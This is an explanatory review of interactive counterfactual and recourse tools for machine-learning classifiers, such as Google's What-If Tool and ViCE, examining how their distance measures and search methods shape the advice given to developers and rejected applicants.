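# Interactive counterfactual tools for machine-learning models: what they offer and where they fall short

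## What these tools do: hypothetical inputs, counterfactuals and recourse

Interactive counterfactual tools let users explore how a machine-learning model would respond if the facts of a case were different. In some, the user changes an input, such as an applicant's income, and sees the new output. Others search for a small change that would turn a rejection into an approval, and some do both. The best known are Google's What-If Tool (2018), ViCE (2020) and GAM Coach (2023). Many of the examples come from lending, but the same methods work on models that screen job applicants or estimate a patient's risk of diabetes.

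People use these tools for different reasons. A developer may want to know whether a model behaves sensibly, while a person the model has rejected wants a different decision next time. A tool that shows clearly how a model behaves may still be of little help to the person who was rejected.

### Features, scores and thresholds

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, such as loans to approve and loans to reject. Developers train it on past cases whose outcomes they know, and training sets the numbers, or weights, inside it. It then works as a fixed formula. It takes in features, which are items of information about a case, such as income, debt or age, and produces a score. A threshold, or cut-off, turns the score into a decision. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a documentation page for the programming library scikit-learn, uses a weather example to distinguish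 scoring from deciding. Estimating the chance of rain is a statistical problem, but whether to take an umbrella is a decision, and two people with the same forecast may decide differently.

Suppose that a lender's model computes

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt

with both amounts in units of $10,000, and that the lender approves any application with a score of at least 5. An applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 2 scores 8 − 6 = 2, three points short.

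Most models are much harder to understand than this one. The small neural network that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained as a demonstration in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* used only three features but had 941 weights. One response is to treat the model as a black box, ignoring its weights and working only with its inputs and outputs. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) took this approach in *The What-If Tool* because developers cannot always access a model's internals, and because a tool that needs only inputs and outputs works with almost any model.

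Wachter and colleagues use the phrase more loosely. They mean that the affected person can follow the explanation without knowing how the model works. Their search procedure still needs access to the model's gradients, which describe how steeply the score changes with each feature. *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 27 methods, therefore classes the procedure as gradient-based and reserves "strict black box" for methods that do not use gradients. The difference matters to anyone outside the organisation that runs the model, who can at best submit inputs and see the results.

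### Making a change, or asking for one

The rejected applicant might wonder what would happen if her income rose by $10,000. To answer this what-if question, the user chooses the change and the tool runs the model again. The new score of 4 shows that the raise would not be enough. The answer takes one run and is exact about what the model would output. But the user has to guess which changes to try, which is easy with two features but can take many attempts with thirty, especially when several features have to change together to flip the decision.

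She might instead ask what would have to change for the lender to approve the loan. The user then specifies the output, and the tool searches for a counterfactual, which is a changed input, close to the original, for which the model gives that output. Wexler and colleagues describe this as the inverse type of hypothetical. *Questioning the AI* (2020), an interview study with 20 design practitioners at IBM, also lists the two separately, as "What if" and "How to be that", among the questions users have about an AI system. It adds "How to still be this", the question of how far a case can change and keep its prediction, which an approved borrower might have.

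*ViCE* (Gomez, Holter and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes its tool from Google's What-If Tool, saying that the What-If Tool shows how an edit changes a prediction, while ViCE searches for the edit. This contrast is a little too sharp, because the What-If Tool also finds counterfactuals by picking the most similar case in the loaded data that got the other result. A case from the data is a plausible input, meaning a combination of feature values that could occur among real cases, but it may differ from the applicant in more ways than approval requires. A tool that constructs its counterfactual from scratch can keep the change smaller, but it may describe a person who could not exist.

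### The search as an optimisation

Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, trace counterfactual explanations to a 2014 article by David Martens and Foster Provost on classifying web pages. There the explanation for an "adult content" label was a set of words without which the page would have escaped it. Wachter and colleagues extended the idea to tables of numbers and stated it as an optimisation problem:

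minimise over x′, maximise over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original case, a list of feature values, and x′ is the changed case the search looks for. The function f is the trained model, so f(x′) is the score of the changed case. The score the user wants is y′, which is 5 in the loan example. The distance d(x, x′) measures how far the changed case is from the original. The number λ (lambda) sets the penalty for missing the target score.

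The distance term alone would be smallest if the input didn't change, while the squared term reaches zero only when the score hits the target. Maximising over λ penalises any miss so heavily that the formula selects the nearest input that gets the desired score. In practice, the program solves the problem with one value of λ, then raises λ and solves it again until the score is close enough to the target. The method closely resembles training, except that the program adjusts the data and holds the weights fixed, rather than the reverse.

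The search lowers its objective step by step and can stop at a local minimum that is not the lowest point overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore run it several times from random starting points and keep the best result, noting that the others can serve as alternative suggestions. Restarting does not always solve the problem. *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) tested the method under many settings and found that one dataset remained difficult, which the study attributes to local minima. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) still uses the same formulation as Wachter and colleagues, combining a distance with a penalty for failing to reach the desired class.

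### How the choice of distance decides the advice

The formula leaves d open, and the choice of d can determine which change counts as smaller. The rejected applicant needs three more points, which either an income rise of 1.5 units or a debt cut of 1 unit would supply. In plain dollars, the debt cut is the smaller change. But suppose that among the lender's applicants, incomes have a standard deviation (a usual measure of spread) of 3 and debts have a standard deviation of 1. Dividing each change by the standard deviation of its feature gives 1.5 / 3 = 0.5 for income and 1 / 1 = 1 for debt, so the income rise is smaller by this measure.

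Squaring the changes before adding them up alters the answer again, because one large change then counts for more than two moderate ones. The nearest counterfactual therefore spreads the change over both features.

| How the tool measures distance | Nearest input that scores 5 |
|---|---|
| Sum of the changes | Debt down by $10,000 |
| Sum of the changes, each divided by its standard deviation | Income up by $15,000 |
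| Sum of the squared changes | Income up by about $4,600, debt down by about $6,900 |
| Sum of the squared changes, each first divided by its standard deviation | Income up by $12,000, debt down by $2,000 |

The model, the applicant and the threshold are the same in every row.

Wachter and colleagues prefer the plain sum to the sum of squares because it tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the result easier to explain. They scale each feature by its median absolute deviation, which is the median distance between the cases and the feature's median. A few extreme cases affect it less than they affect the standard deviation, which the What-If Tool uses for numeric features.

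Their demonstration shows that an unscaled distance can lead to impossible recommendations. The network predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score, and the aim was to find changes that would bring each student to an average prediction. One student had a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With unscaled squared distance, the recommended changes raised the exam score to 20.6 and the grade-point average to an impossible 8.4. This distance counts a one-point change in either measure equally, although grade averages span a few points and exam scores span dozens. With the scaled sum, the grade-point average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

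Scaling removes absurdities of this kind, but it does not measure the effort a change takes. A $15,000 raise can be hard for a person to get even though incomes differ widely between people. Wachter and colleagues offer their distance measure as a sensible first choice that should be refined for the subject and task.

### Counterfactuals about a model and about the world

Wexler and colleagues warn that "counterfactual" in this sense can cause confusion, because Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who did much to formalise causal reasoning, uses the word differently. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions into three levels. The lowest is association, such as what a doctor can infer about a disease from a symptom. The next is intervention, such as whether taking aspirin will cure a headache. The highest is counterfactuals,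 which concern what would have happened had things gone otherwise. An example is what Joe, who has two years of college and earns a certain salary, would earn had he finished. Data on what people earn are not enough to answer this. It also requires structural equations, which state how schooling and other causes produce a salary.

The loan counterfactual needs none of this. If the applicant's debt were 1 instead of 2, the score would be 5, and running the model once proves it. The statement is about a fixed formula, so it would hold even if the formula predicted repayment poorly. Shmueli and colleagues add that a causal study fixes a condition, such as a new drug, and estimates the outcome, whereas a counterfactual explanation fixes the outcome and looks for a condition that would produce it.

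Wachter and colleagues admit that their method treats features as independent, although in practice a change in one may change another. They defend this by arguing that causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to a lay person, and that a counterfactual can help without one, for example by pointing someone to an incorrect figure in their file. This defence is convincing for finding errors, but less so for advice on what to do next, because that advice has to work in practice as well as in the calculation.

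### Recourse, and who is asking

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as a person's ability to get an unfavourable decision changed by acting on the model's inputs. Recourse depends on which changes are actionable. A person may be able to change their income but not their age, and can gain a doctorate but not lose one. The paper's method covers models that add up weighted features, as the loan formula does. It replaces distance with a measure of how hard each change is to make, and searches only among changes the person could make. If none of these changes leads to approval, the method proves it. A failed gradient search can't prove this, because it may have missed a solution.

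Some people have no recourse, and a stricter threshold can put them in that position. If the lender in the example required a score of 9, paying off the entire debt would raise the applicant's score only to 8, so she would have no way to get the loan unless her income could rise.

Which features are actionable also varies between people. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes features that nobody can be expected to change, such as race, from features that a particular person cannot change in their circumstances. Income, for example, is actionable in general, but many people cannot change theirs. Some tools therefore let the user lock a feature and search again for counterfactuals that leave it unchanged.

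How useful a counterfactual is depends on who reads it. For two of the five law students whom Wachter and colleagues present, both black, the suggested change combined a higher exam score with being white. A practitioner, someone who builds, tests or operates the model, learns something important from this, that the prediction depends on race. (A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the prediction is independent of race, because it describes only some of the features on which the prediction depends.) The affected person, about whom the model makes its decision, cannot change her race, though she might use the counterfactual to contest the result. Wachter and colleagues focused on the affected person throughout, and wanted explanations to help her understand a decision, contest it, and learn what would bring a better one. Budde and colleagues hold that counterfactuals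 computed without causal knowledge are mainly good for auditing and debugging.

The tools mostly reach people other than the applicant. Wexler and colleagues at first hoped to serve journalists and activists, but the What-If Tool requires a trained model and a dataset, and its audience turned out to be more technical. Gomez and colleagues designed ViCE for a go-between, such as a loan officer who wants to get a rejected application approved. The applicant may get only reason codes, a ranked list of the features that counted most against her. A code such as "debt too high" gives no target value, so she would not learn from it that owing $10,000 less would have been enough.

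Several kinds of evidence bear on whether these tools help. A developer's case report can show that a tool once exposed a real fault, but not how often it misses one. A demonstration on sample data shows that a method runs and gives sensible-looking output. Usage logs and small usability studies record what people do with an interface, often with nothing to compare it against. Controlled experiments include a comparison and can test whether people understand more or choose better plans. Theory can identify conditions under which advice drawn from a model fails, and looking at systems in public use shows what rejected people get to see. The most direct test would be to take rejected applicants who had used such a tool and follow them through to their next application.

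## Case reports: the What-If Tool in the hands of model developers

The people who built the first interactive counterfactual tools supported them largely with case reports, in which someone tried the tool on a real model and found something unexpected. Wexler and colleagues give three such reports for Google's What-If Tool. *Interacting with predictions* (Krause, Perer and Ng, 2016) had already presented some of the tool's functions in Prospector, a system for inspecting medical risk models.

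### Prospector and the partial dependence plot

Prospector treats the model as a black box. Its main display is the partial dependence plot, which shows how a model's average score changes as one feature varies. To find the height of the curve at a value v, the program sets the feature to v in every record of the dataset, leaves the other features as they are, runs the model on each altered record and averages the scores:

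pd(v) = (1/N) × Σ pred(xᵢ), with the chosen feature set to v in every record xᵢ

Here N is the number of records and pred is the model. Perer's slides, *Data-Driven Healthcare*, give a toy example with eight patients. If all eight have a body-mass index of 30, the model classifies seven as sick, so the curve's value at 30 is 7/8.

Krause, Perer and Bertini (2016), in *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models*, describe a fault that one of these plots exposed. They expected a patient's predicted risk to rise with blood glucose, but the curve had a valley at the average glucose value. A histogram under the plot showed that most patients had exactly that value. Many of them had no glucose measurement, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average. For these patients the value did not reflect their health, which explains the valley. The filled-in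 values would also distort the answer for a patient who asked what would happen if her glucose fell to the average, because they would account for part of the drop in her predicted risk.

Prospector also lets the user examine one patient at a time, dragging a slider to change a feature and seeing the score respond immediately. It greys out values known to be impossible, and the slider snaps back to the last possible one. In Perer's example, a patient with a body-mass index of 22 and a glucose level of 160 has a score of 0.95. Lowering these to 20 and 140 reduces the score to 0.45. Prospector can also rank the features by how much changing each would affect the prediction, and mark a suggested new value for each, so it already performs a simple search, one feature at a time.

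Prospector's developers tested it in a four-month case study with five data scientists who were predicting the onset of diabetes for 4,000 patients. The people who tried its sliders were professional model builders, although a question such as "what would lower this patient's risk?" matters most to patients and doctors.

### What the What-If Tool does

The What-If Tool runs inside TensorBoard, the dashboard for Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow, or in a notebook, a document that combines code with its results. Wexler and colleagues estimate that an ordinary laptop can handle about 100,000 records with 10 to 100 features each, or about 2,000 small images.

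Each record appears as a dot, and the user can sort and colour the dots by any feature or by the model's output. Clicking a dot opens a list of the record's feature values. The user can change any of them and rerun the model to see the new score and how much it changed. The user can also copy a record and compare several edited versions with the original.

The tool draws partial dependence plots in two forms. One averages over the whole dataset, as Prospector does. The other shows how a single record's score changes as one feature varies and the rest stay fixed, which statisticians usually call an individual conditional expectation curve. The two can differ, because an average can look flat when a feature raises the score for some people and lowers it for others. For a numeric feature, the tool computes the score at ten evenly spaced values between the lowest and highest in the data, unless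 the user sets another range. A horizontal line marks the threshold, so the user can see where the decision would flip.

In a separate tab, the user states how bad a wrong approval is compared with a wrong rejection, and the tool finds the threshold that suits that weighting on the loaded data. It can also set a different threshold for each group to satisfy a chosen definition of fairness. One option, demographic parity, requires the model to give a positive prediction to a similar share of each group. When Wexler and colleagues applied it to men and women in census data, the tool raised the threshold for men and lowered it for women.

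These controls change decisions without changing anyone's features. An applicant whose score falls just short could get the loan with the same income and debt if the lender lowered the threshold slightly. But she cannot change the threshold herself, and she would not learn of this possibility from a counterfactual about her income or debt.

### Finding the nearest record with a different prediction

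Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023), in *counterfactuals*, a software package that includes the What-If Tool's search for counterfactuals, write the search as

x′ = the record in X̃ with the smallest d(x, x*)

where x* is the selected record and X̃ is the set of records with a different predicted class. The search cannot get stuck in a local minimum, because it simply compares all the candidates. It can fail only if the dataset contains no record with another prediction.

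The distance d combines a separate difference for each feature:

- For a numeric feature, it is the absolute difference between the two values, divided by the feature's standard deviation across the dataset.
- For a categorical feature, such as occupation, it is 0 if the two values match. Otherwise it is the probability that two randomly chosen records share a value for that feature.

The user can combine these differences with the L1 norm, which adds them up, or the L2 norm, which takes the square root of the sum of their squares. Wexler and colleagues made L1 the default because non-experts find it more intuitive, and added L2 after early users asked for it.

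Dandl and colleagues compare the unusual rule for categories with the standard Gower distance, which gives every mismatched category a difference of 1, however common its values are. They classify the method as one that looks for counterfactuals that have the desired prediction, are close to the original and are plausible. They do not list actionability among its aims, so the search can return someone younger or from another country.

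Wexler and colleagues describe no way to lock a feature in this search. A user can keep any feature fixed by editing a record by hand, but then has to guess which other values to try. According to TensorBoard's release notes, version 2.1 let users supply their own distance function for counterfactuals. With some code, a user could therefore penalize changes in age so heavily that the search would avoid them wherever possible. But the search can return only existing records, and each feature the user wants to hold fixed rules out more of them. A modest dataset may contain no approved applicant with the same age, occupation and family status as the rejected one.

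### A score that rises in both directions

Wexler and colleagues demonstrate the search on US census records, with models that predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. They loaded 500 records and two models, a neural network and a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features as the lender's formula does. They then selected a person for whom the linear classifier predicted a high income but the network predicted a low one, with a score of 0.336 for the high-income class. This person had reported a capital gain of $3,411, which is profit from selling assets such as shares.

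Raising the capital gain to $20,000 and rerunning the network made the score jump to 0.991 and flipped the prediction. The nearest counterfactual, a real person whom the network placed in the high-income class, had a capital gain of $0, was slightly younger and worked longer hours. This complicates what the first result suggests, which is that the network treats larger gains as a sign of higher income.

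The two results are compatible because the network's score does not rise steadily with capital gains. The partial dependence plot shows that the network associates a small gain with low income and a large one with high income, while a gain of zero does not lower the score as a small gain does. About 90% of the records have a gain of zero, and they include people with all sorts of incomes, so a zero is weak evidence about income and the score depends on the other features. The score dips at small gains such as $3,411, so either a gain of zero or a larger gain can raise it. The linear classifier cannot produce a dip because its score either always rises or always falls as a feature increases.

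The distance explains why the search returned someone with no capital gain instead of a large one. A gain of $0 is about a fifth as far from $3,411 as a gain of $20,000 is, whatever the standard deviation, and far more people have a gain of zero.

The counterfactual alone does not prove that removing the capital gain would flip the prediction, since age and working hours differ too. A single-record plot can separate these effects because it holds the other features fixed, but its default settings could hide the dip. Capital gains in the data run up to $100,000, so ten evenly spaced values over that range are about $11,000 apart, and the whole dip could fall between the first two. A user would have to suspect a problem and choose a narrower range.

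A developer would learn from this example that the network has a peculiar rule worth investigating. The example would be absurd as advice, because giving up a profit of $3,411 doesn't make anyone a high earner.

### Three case reports

In one case, a machine-learning researcher at a large technology company wanted to know how different features affected a regression model (one that predicts a number instead of a class) already in production. The researcher loaded 2,000 random records from the test data, edited some by hand and then looked at the partial dependence plots. For one feature, the plot was completely flat for every record the researcher checked, although the feature should have mattered a great deal.

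A flat plot can mean that the model learned to ignore the feature, perhaps because another feature carried the same information, or that the feature never reached the model. The researcher became suspicious after seeing the plot, checked the code, and found a bug that had kept the feature from reaching the model in production for some time.

In another report, a software engineer compared two versions of a model that predicts a patient's health measurement from an earlier measurement, the time since then and some other features. The older version almost always predicted higher values than the newer one. The engineer plotted the value to be predicted against the earlier measurement in each version's training data. In the older data, the value to be predicted was unexpectedly almost always the larger of the two. The code that prepared the data had swapped the first and last measurements, so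 the older model had been trained to predict the earlier measurement from the later one. The usual error checks had missed the mistake because the same code had prepared the training, validation and test data.

The engineer found this fault by comparing two models and plotting their data, which many other tools can do. Hypothetical inputs contributed little, so the case supports looking closely at data but provides little evidence about whether counterfactuals help.

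The remaining case report does depend on counterfactuals. MIT students studied the stop-and-frisk practices of the Boston police, using a city dataset of more than 150,000 encounters from 2011 to 2015. They trained a linear classifier to predict whether officers would search or frisk a person they had stopped. Its features included the person's age, race, gender and criminal record, the date, time and place of the encounter, and the officer's name. The students hoped that probing the model would show how the department made its decisions.

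The students focused on encounters with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. For many of these, the nearest counterfactual differed only in the officer, once they set aside the date and time. They had not planned to examine the officer's role. They concluded that age, gender and race mattered, as they had expected, but that the officer mattered most.

They also compared racial groups using the tool's equal opportunity fairness measure. They concluded that white people had the greatest advantage in the model and Hispanic people a slight one, while Asian people were at a significant disadvantage and Black people at a slight one.

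All three reports are success stories selected by the tool's own developers. The two from the technology company carry some weight because they led to bugs that the people involved could confirm in the code and that people familiar with the systems had missed. The students' conclusion is harder to assess because no bug in the code could confirm it. Judging how often the tool exposes faults would require knowing how many people used it and found nothing, and how many faults they overlooked. The reports also do not show that the tool works better than other methods, since nobody examined the same models without it.

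### Why the officer was a cheap change

The distance formula gives a reason to doubt part of the students' conclusion. The argument below is an inference from the formula that Wexler and colleagues do not report, and it assumes that the students stored the officer as a category.

When two records differ on a categorical feature, the tool adds the probability that two random records would share a value. To calculate this, square the share of records that have each value and add up the squares. If 90% of records have one value and 10% have another, the result is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If 500 officers each appear equally often, it is 500 × (1/500)² = 0.002. (The number of officers is only an illustration.)

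| How common the feature's values are | Cost of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Two values, 90% and 10% | 0.82 |
| Two values, 50% each | 0.50 |
| Five equally common values | 0.20 |
| 500 equally common values | 0.002 |

Changing a feature with a 90/10 split thus adds about 400 times as much distance as changing the officer. Suppose nine in ten of the people in the police data were men. With the L1 norm, a record that differed only in gender would be at a distance of 0.82. A record with a different officer and an age difference of 0.8 standard deviations would be at 0.802, so the tool would treat it as closer. Under the Gower distance, a different officer would add as much distance as a different gender.

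The rule makes some sense as a measure of similarity. Two random encounters nearly always involve different officers, so a difference in officer is only weak evidence that they are unalike. The rule is much less suitable for finding which feature matters most to the model. When records with a different officer have the other prediction, the search will tend to return them, even if a change of gender or race would also have flipped the prediction.

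The students' basic observation still holds despite this objection, because the distance affects which records the user sees but not the model's predictions. If two encounters match on everything except the officer, date and time, and the model gives them different predictions, at least one of those three features must be responsible. Changing only the officer and running the model again would show whether the officer alone was enough to change the prediction.

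The formula undermines the claim that the officer was the most important feature. How often a feature appears in the nearest counterfactuals depends partly on how much changing it adds to the distance, and the officer was probably among the features that added the least. The choice of encounters also matters, because at a score near 0.5 even a feature with a small weight can flip the prediction. With hundreds of officers, at least one is likely to have a large enough weight to do so, whereas a feature with two values offers only one alternative.

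A fairer comparison would be to take a random sample of encounters, replace one feature at a time with a value drawn at random from the data, and count how often the prediction flipped. The What-If Tool did not make such counts easy. In July 2020, a user asked in the tool's Google Groups forum, *What-If Tool*, how to retrieve results with code, and the developer replied that exporting a record's nearest counterfactual was not possible.

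Officers work in particular districts and on particular shifts, so an officer's name may stand in for circumstances that the other features record only roughly. The model might then rely heavily on the name even if every officer would have acted the same way in the same situation. The finding is a good reason to investigate how individual officers behave, but it does not establish that they behave differently.

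A person the police have frisked cannot use this counterfactual to avoid being frisked again, because people do not choose which officer stops them. It could support a complaint if further evidence showed that the actual decision depended on who was on duty.

### Fifteen months of user studies

Wexler and colleagues developed the tool over 15 months, beginning with a prototype that let people do little more than edit a record and rerun the model. They recruited four teams and eight individuals within their company who were already building TensorFlow models. The participants set up the prototype with their own models and data and thought aloud while exploring it. They then used it in their daily work for two to three weeks, and the tool's developers interviewed them afterwards.

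After releasing the tool publicly, the developers held a workshop with five machine-learning novices who brought their own data. More than 70 people from the local data-science community attended another workshop, at Harvard. These studies helped the developers decide what to build but did not measure whether people understood their models better with the tool than without it.

The studies also led the developers to narrow the audience from journalists and activists to people with some machine-learning experience, such as computer-science students, data scientists and product managers. Many people in this group had still never encountered partial dependence plots or counterfactuals, so the developers added explanations throughout the interface. They still listed reducing the necessary expertise as an important future goal.

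In *Towards Responsible AI*, Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues (2022) reviewed several fairness tools, including the What-If Tool. They found that most research on these tools served data scientists and machine-learning experts, not specialists such as loan officers or the people who use the resulting systems.

In an early version of the What-If Tool, moving a threshold immediately rearranged the dots that represented the records. Users in the studies found the constant movement confusing, and it slowed the tool down, although designers usually consider such live links between controls and displays a strength. The developers replaced the dots in the tab with the threshold controls with summary charts and tables counting correct and incorrect predictions, which users liked much better.

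Outside researchers have rarely tested the What-If Tool. One exception is Ahn and Lin (2019), who compared it with FairSight, their own fairness tool. Their 20 participants, mostly graduate students who knew machine learning, used both tools in random order on German credit data. The task was to choose applicants likely to repay a loan, while not discriminating against women. Participants answered questions by pointing to the relevant information on the screen. On the nine questions that both tools could answer, they were right 80% of the time with the What-If Tool and 95% of the time with FairSight.

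Ahn and Lin based the questions on the framework behind their own tool, which gave that tool an advantage. They also measured whether people could locate information, which is easier than discovering an unknown bug. Participants gave the What-If Tool some of its better ratings, 3.5 out of 5, for explaining individual cases through counterfactuals and for its partial dependence plots. Its main weakness was comparing several outcomes.

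### Whether the tool is still maintained

The What-If Tool is still available in 2026, but active development has ended. RepositoryStats, a site that tracks open-source projects, dates the latest release, version 1.8.1, to October 2021. PyPI's *witwidget* page still listed that version as the current one for notebooks in November 2026. When a user asked for a new function on the Google Groups forum in November 2022, the developer replied that there were "no plans to add new features such as this", though he was still helping people with questions in October 2023. Ecosyste.ms, another tracking site, recorded the most recent change to the code in September 2024.

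According to the release notes for TensorBoard 2.13, the What-If Tool is unsupported and its dashboard now redirects users to the Learning Interpretability Tool, a newer Google tool for text, images and tables. The change avoids errors caused by incompatible versions of another piece of software. Newcomers may not realise that the What-If Tool is unsupported, because TensorFlow's *Model Understanding with the What-If Tool Dashboard* still explained in June 2026 how to open it in TensorBoard.

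The counterfactual search is simple enough that people could keep using it without the program. Researchers often use it as a baseline when they test newer methods, and the package by Dandl and colleagues includes a version that can return several nearby records instead of one. This version uses the Gower distance by default, so if an analyst repeated the students' search with it, a change of officer would no longer add so little to the distance.

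## Demonstrations on sample data: ViCE, AdViCE and DECE

The evidence for ViCE, AdViCE and DECE comes mostly from demonstrations in which their developers trained a model on a public dataset and described what a user of the tool would see. In the What-If Tool's case reports, by contrast, people examined models they had some reason to care about. The demonstrations include the tools' actual suggestions, so readers can judge them, and some would be harmful to follow.

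### How ViCE searches

Gomez and colleagues adapted ViCE's search from Martens and Provost's method of removing words from web pages. Because a feature such as income can take thousands of values, whereas a word is only present or absent, ViCE first divides each feature's range into ten bins. To set the bins, it fits a Gaussian (a bell-shaped curve) to the feature's values. The eight middle bins cover four standard deviations, and the two outer bins hold anything more extreme. If that range is centered on the mean, each middle bin is half a standard deviation wide.

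The search then repeats a simple routine:

1. For each unlocked feature, move the value up one bin, then down one bin, and run the model on both versions.
2. Keep the single move that shifts the score furthest towards the other decision.
3. Start again from the new position, and stop when the score crosses 50% or the limits allow no further move. A counterfactual may change at most five features, and none of them by more than five bins.

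This is a greedy search, because it makes the best immediate change at each step without considering later ones. It needs relatively few runs of the model. With 20 features, each round takes 40 runs, and the limits allow about 25 rounds, or 1,000 runs. Trying every combination of ten bins for 20 features would take 10²⁰ runs.

ViCE uses bins in place of a distance formula. Moving any feature by one bin counts as one step, so the tool in effect measures changes in standard deviations. In the lender's formula from the first section, raising income by half a standard deviation ($15,000) adds 3 points, while cutting debt by half a standard deviation ($5,000) adds 1.5. A search of this kind would raise the applicant's income by one bin and stop. The table in that section gives the same answer when distance is the sum of the changes, each divided by its feature's standard deviation.

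Greedy search suits a formula like the lender's because the gain from one move does not depend on the others. It can go wrong when features work in combination. Suppose that a neural network gives an applicant a score of 40%, and that it rewards low debt only in people who have been in their job for a while:

| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Income up by 1, 2, 3 or 4 bins | 44%, 47%, 49%, 51% |
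| Debt down by 1 bin | 41% |
| Time in job up by 1 bin | 41% |
| Debt down by 1 bin and time in job up by 1 bin | 52% |

The search first raises income, which adds four points, while changing either of the other features would add one. Raising income also adds the most in the next three rounds, with gains of three, two and two points. The search stops at 51%, after raising income by four bins, or two standard deviations. Small changes to debt and time in job would have been enough, but the search never tests them together. If the applicant locked her income, the search would have to start with debt or time in job, and would find this shorter route on its second move. Locking a feature can therefore lead to better advice even for someone who could change it.

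ViCE's search can also stall and miss a counterfactual that exists. This can happen with a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of cut-offs. Its score changes in jumps, so moving any one feature by one bin may make no difference even where moving two bins would flip the decision.

### What the user sees

ViCE gives each feature its own column and marks the case's value on it. Purple shading shows the distribution of other cases' values, and the user can limit it to cases that turned out well or to those that turned out badly. A bar shows the score as a percentage. Arrows mark the suggested changes, one for each bin, with the current and suggested values written beside them. Green arrows lead towards a favourable decision and red ones towards an unfavourable one. The user can exclude a feature from the search by clicking its lock icon, and reloading produces a new counterfactual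 if one exists within the limits.

Gomez and colleagues designed this display around four questions compiled from published work: how the case compares with others, which features affect the prediction most, what changes would flip it, and whether changes to actionable features alone could do so. The search directly addresses the last two, but the display does not adequately show which features matter most. Its sort button orders features by how far the case's values lie from the average, and an unusual value need not affect the score. Gomez and colleagues mention sorting by importance as a possible improvement.

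The ViCE paper also states several limits. The tool cannot properly handle categorical features, such as occupation, or models with more than two classes. The screen has room for about 30 features. Users cannot ask an ordinary what-if question by entering their own change and seeing its effect.

ViCE mostly finds counterfactuals for cases with scores near 50%, because flipping a very low score usually takes larger changes than the search allows. Rejected people with the lowest scores are therefore the least likely to get a suggestion.

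### A home-credit applicant at 29%

For their main demonstration, Gomez and colleagues used records of homeowners who had applied for a line of credit. The credit-scoring company FICO had released the records for a competition on explainable machine learning. The model predicts whether a borrower will always pay on time or fall at least 90 days behind at some point. One feature, the External Risk Estimate, was so strongly related to the outcome that it could have dominated the results. Applicants cannot act on it directly, so Gomez and colleagues locked it from the start.

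They then picked a client with a score of 29%, whom the model had correctly classed as a bad risk, and played the part of a user who locks one feature after another:

| What the user has locked | What ViCE suggests |
|---|---|
| External Risk Estimate | Many more accounts in good standing, a much longer time since the last missed payment, and slightly more credit inquiries |
| The time-based features in that suggestion as well | A change in the average age of the accounts |
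| The average age of the accounts as well | Nothing within the limits |

When they unlocked the External Risk Estimate again, ViCE recommended a large change in that instead.

This sequence is useful to a loan officer, the kind of user Gomez and colleagues had in mind, because it suggests that this client has few ways to change the model's decision if she needs the money soon. It does not prove that she has no recourse, since a different search or looser limits might find other changes that would work. Locking the time-based features is also not fully realistic, because her existing accounts will age and, if she keeps paying on time, the months since her last missed payment will increase.

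### True of the model, bad as advice

The first suggestion includes a small rise in the number of credit inquiries in the last six months. Lenders usually make such an inquiry when someone applies for credit, so to follow this suggestion the client would have to apply for credit she does not want. Gomez and colleagues comment that "all of these changes are manageable", and worry only that the time-based ones may take too long.

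The suggestion is correct about the model, but applying for more loans does not make a person more likely to repay one, and other lenders may well count the inquiries against her.

The paper's other example, which is worse, concerns a patient whom a model had wrongly placed in the group at risk of diabetes. Her age and blood glucose were well above average, yet ViCE recommended slightly higher blood pressure and slightly greater skin thickness (the width of a pinched fold of skin, a rough measure of body fat). Gomez and colleagues write that, according to the model, the patient would need these increases "to become healthy", and they present this as an example of how such information benefits users.

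A patient who took the arrows literally would try to put on fat and raise her blood pressure. The model predicts a lower risk after changes that doctors would consider unhealthy, and its prediction for this patient was also wrong, so a developer has good reason to look at the training data.

The search has no way to avoid such suggestions because it compares moves up and down only by their effect on the score. The lock freezes a feature in both directions, so a user cannot set ViCE to let blood pressure fall but not rise. A one-way lock would have excluded all three of these changes, although the next suggestion might have been just as strange.

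### AdViCE: looking for patterns in many counterfactuals

A developer needs to see the counterfactuals for many cases together to tell whether an odd suggestion is part of a pattern or specific to one case. Gomez, Holter and colleagues (2021) built a second tool, *AdViCE*, to give people who develop and test models this view. It keeps ViCE's greedy search and extends it to categorical features by letting it switch between categories.

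AdViCE shows two groups of cases side by side. The user chooses each group by its range of scores, by feature values or by whether the model's predictions were right. She can compare, for example, good borrowers the model approved with bad borrowers it approved by mistake. Histograms show how the groups differ on each feature. Curved arrows between the bars show the counterfactuals, and the arrows pile up where many cases need the same change. Most counterfactuals change several features, so hovering over an arrow shows all the changes in that counterfactual.

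Gomez and colleagues used AdViCE to compare rightly and wrongly approved applicants in the home-credit data. The two groups looked almost identical. The clearest difference was in the External Risk Estimate, where more than half of the rightly approved applicants, but fewer than a fifth of the wrongly approved ones, had values from 80 to 82. The arrows, unlike the histograms, showed that nearly every counterfactual changed the average age of the applicant's accounts, which nobody can do quickly. Gomez and colleagues considered this a defect in a model meant for real applicants.

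Credit inquiries appeared again in the counterfactuals for rejected applicants, many of which raised the number of recent inquiries by a large amount, to levels beyond those of the approved applicants. This time Gomez and colleagues treated the suggestion as a warning sign. They suggested that either the model's representation of a good applicant was distorted or they had set the search limits too loosely.

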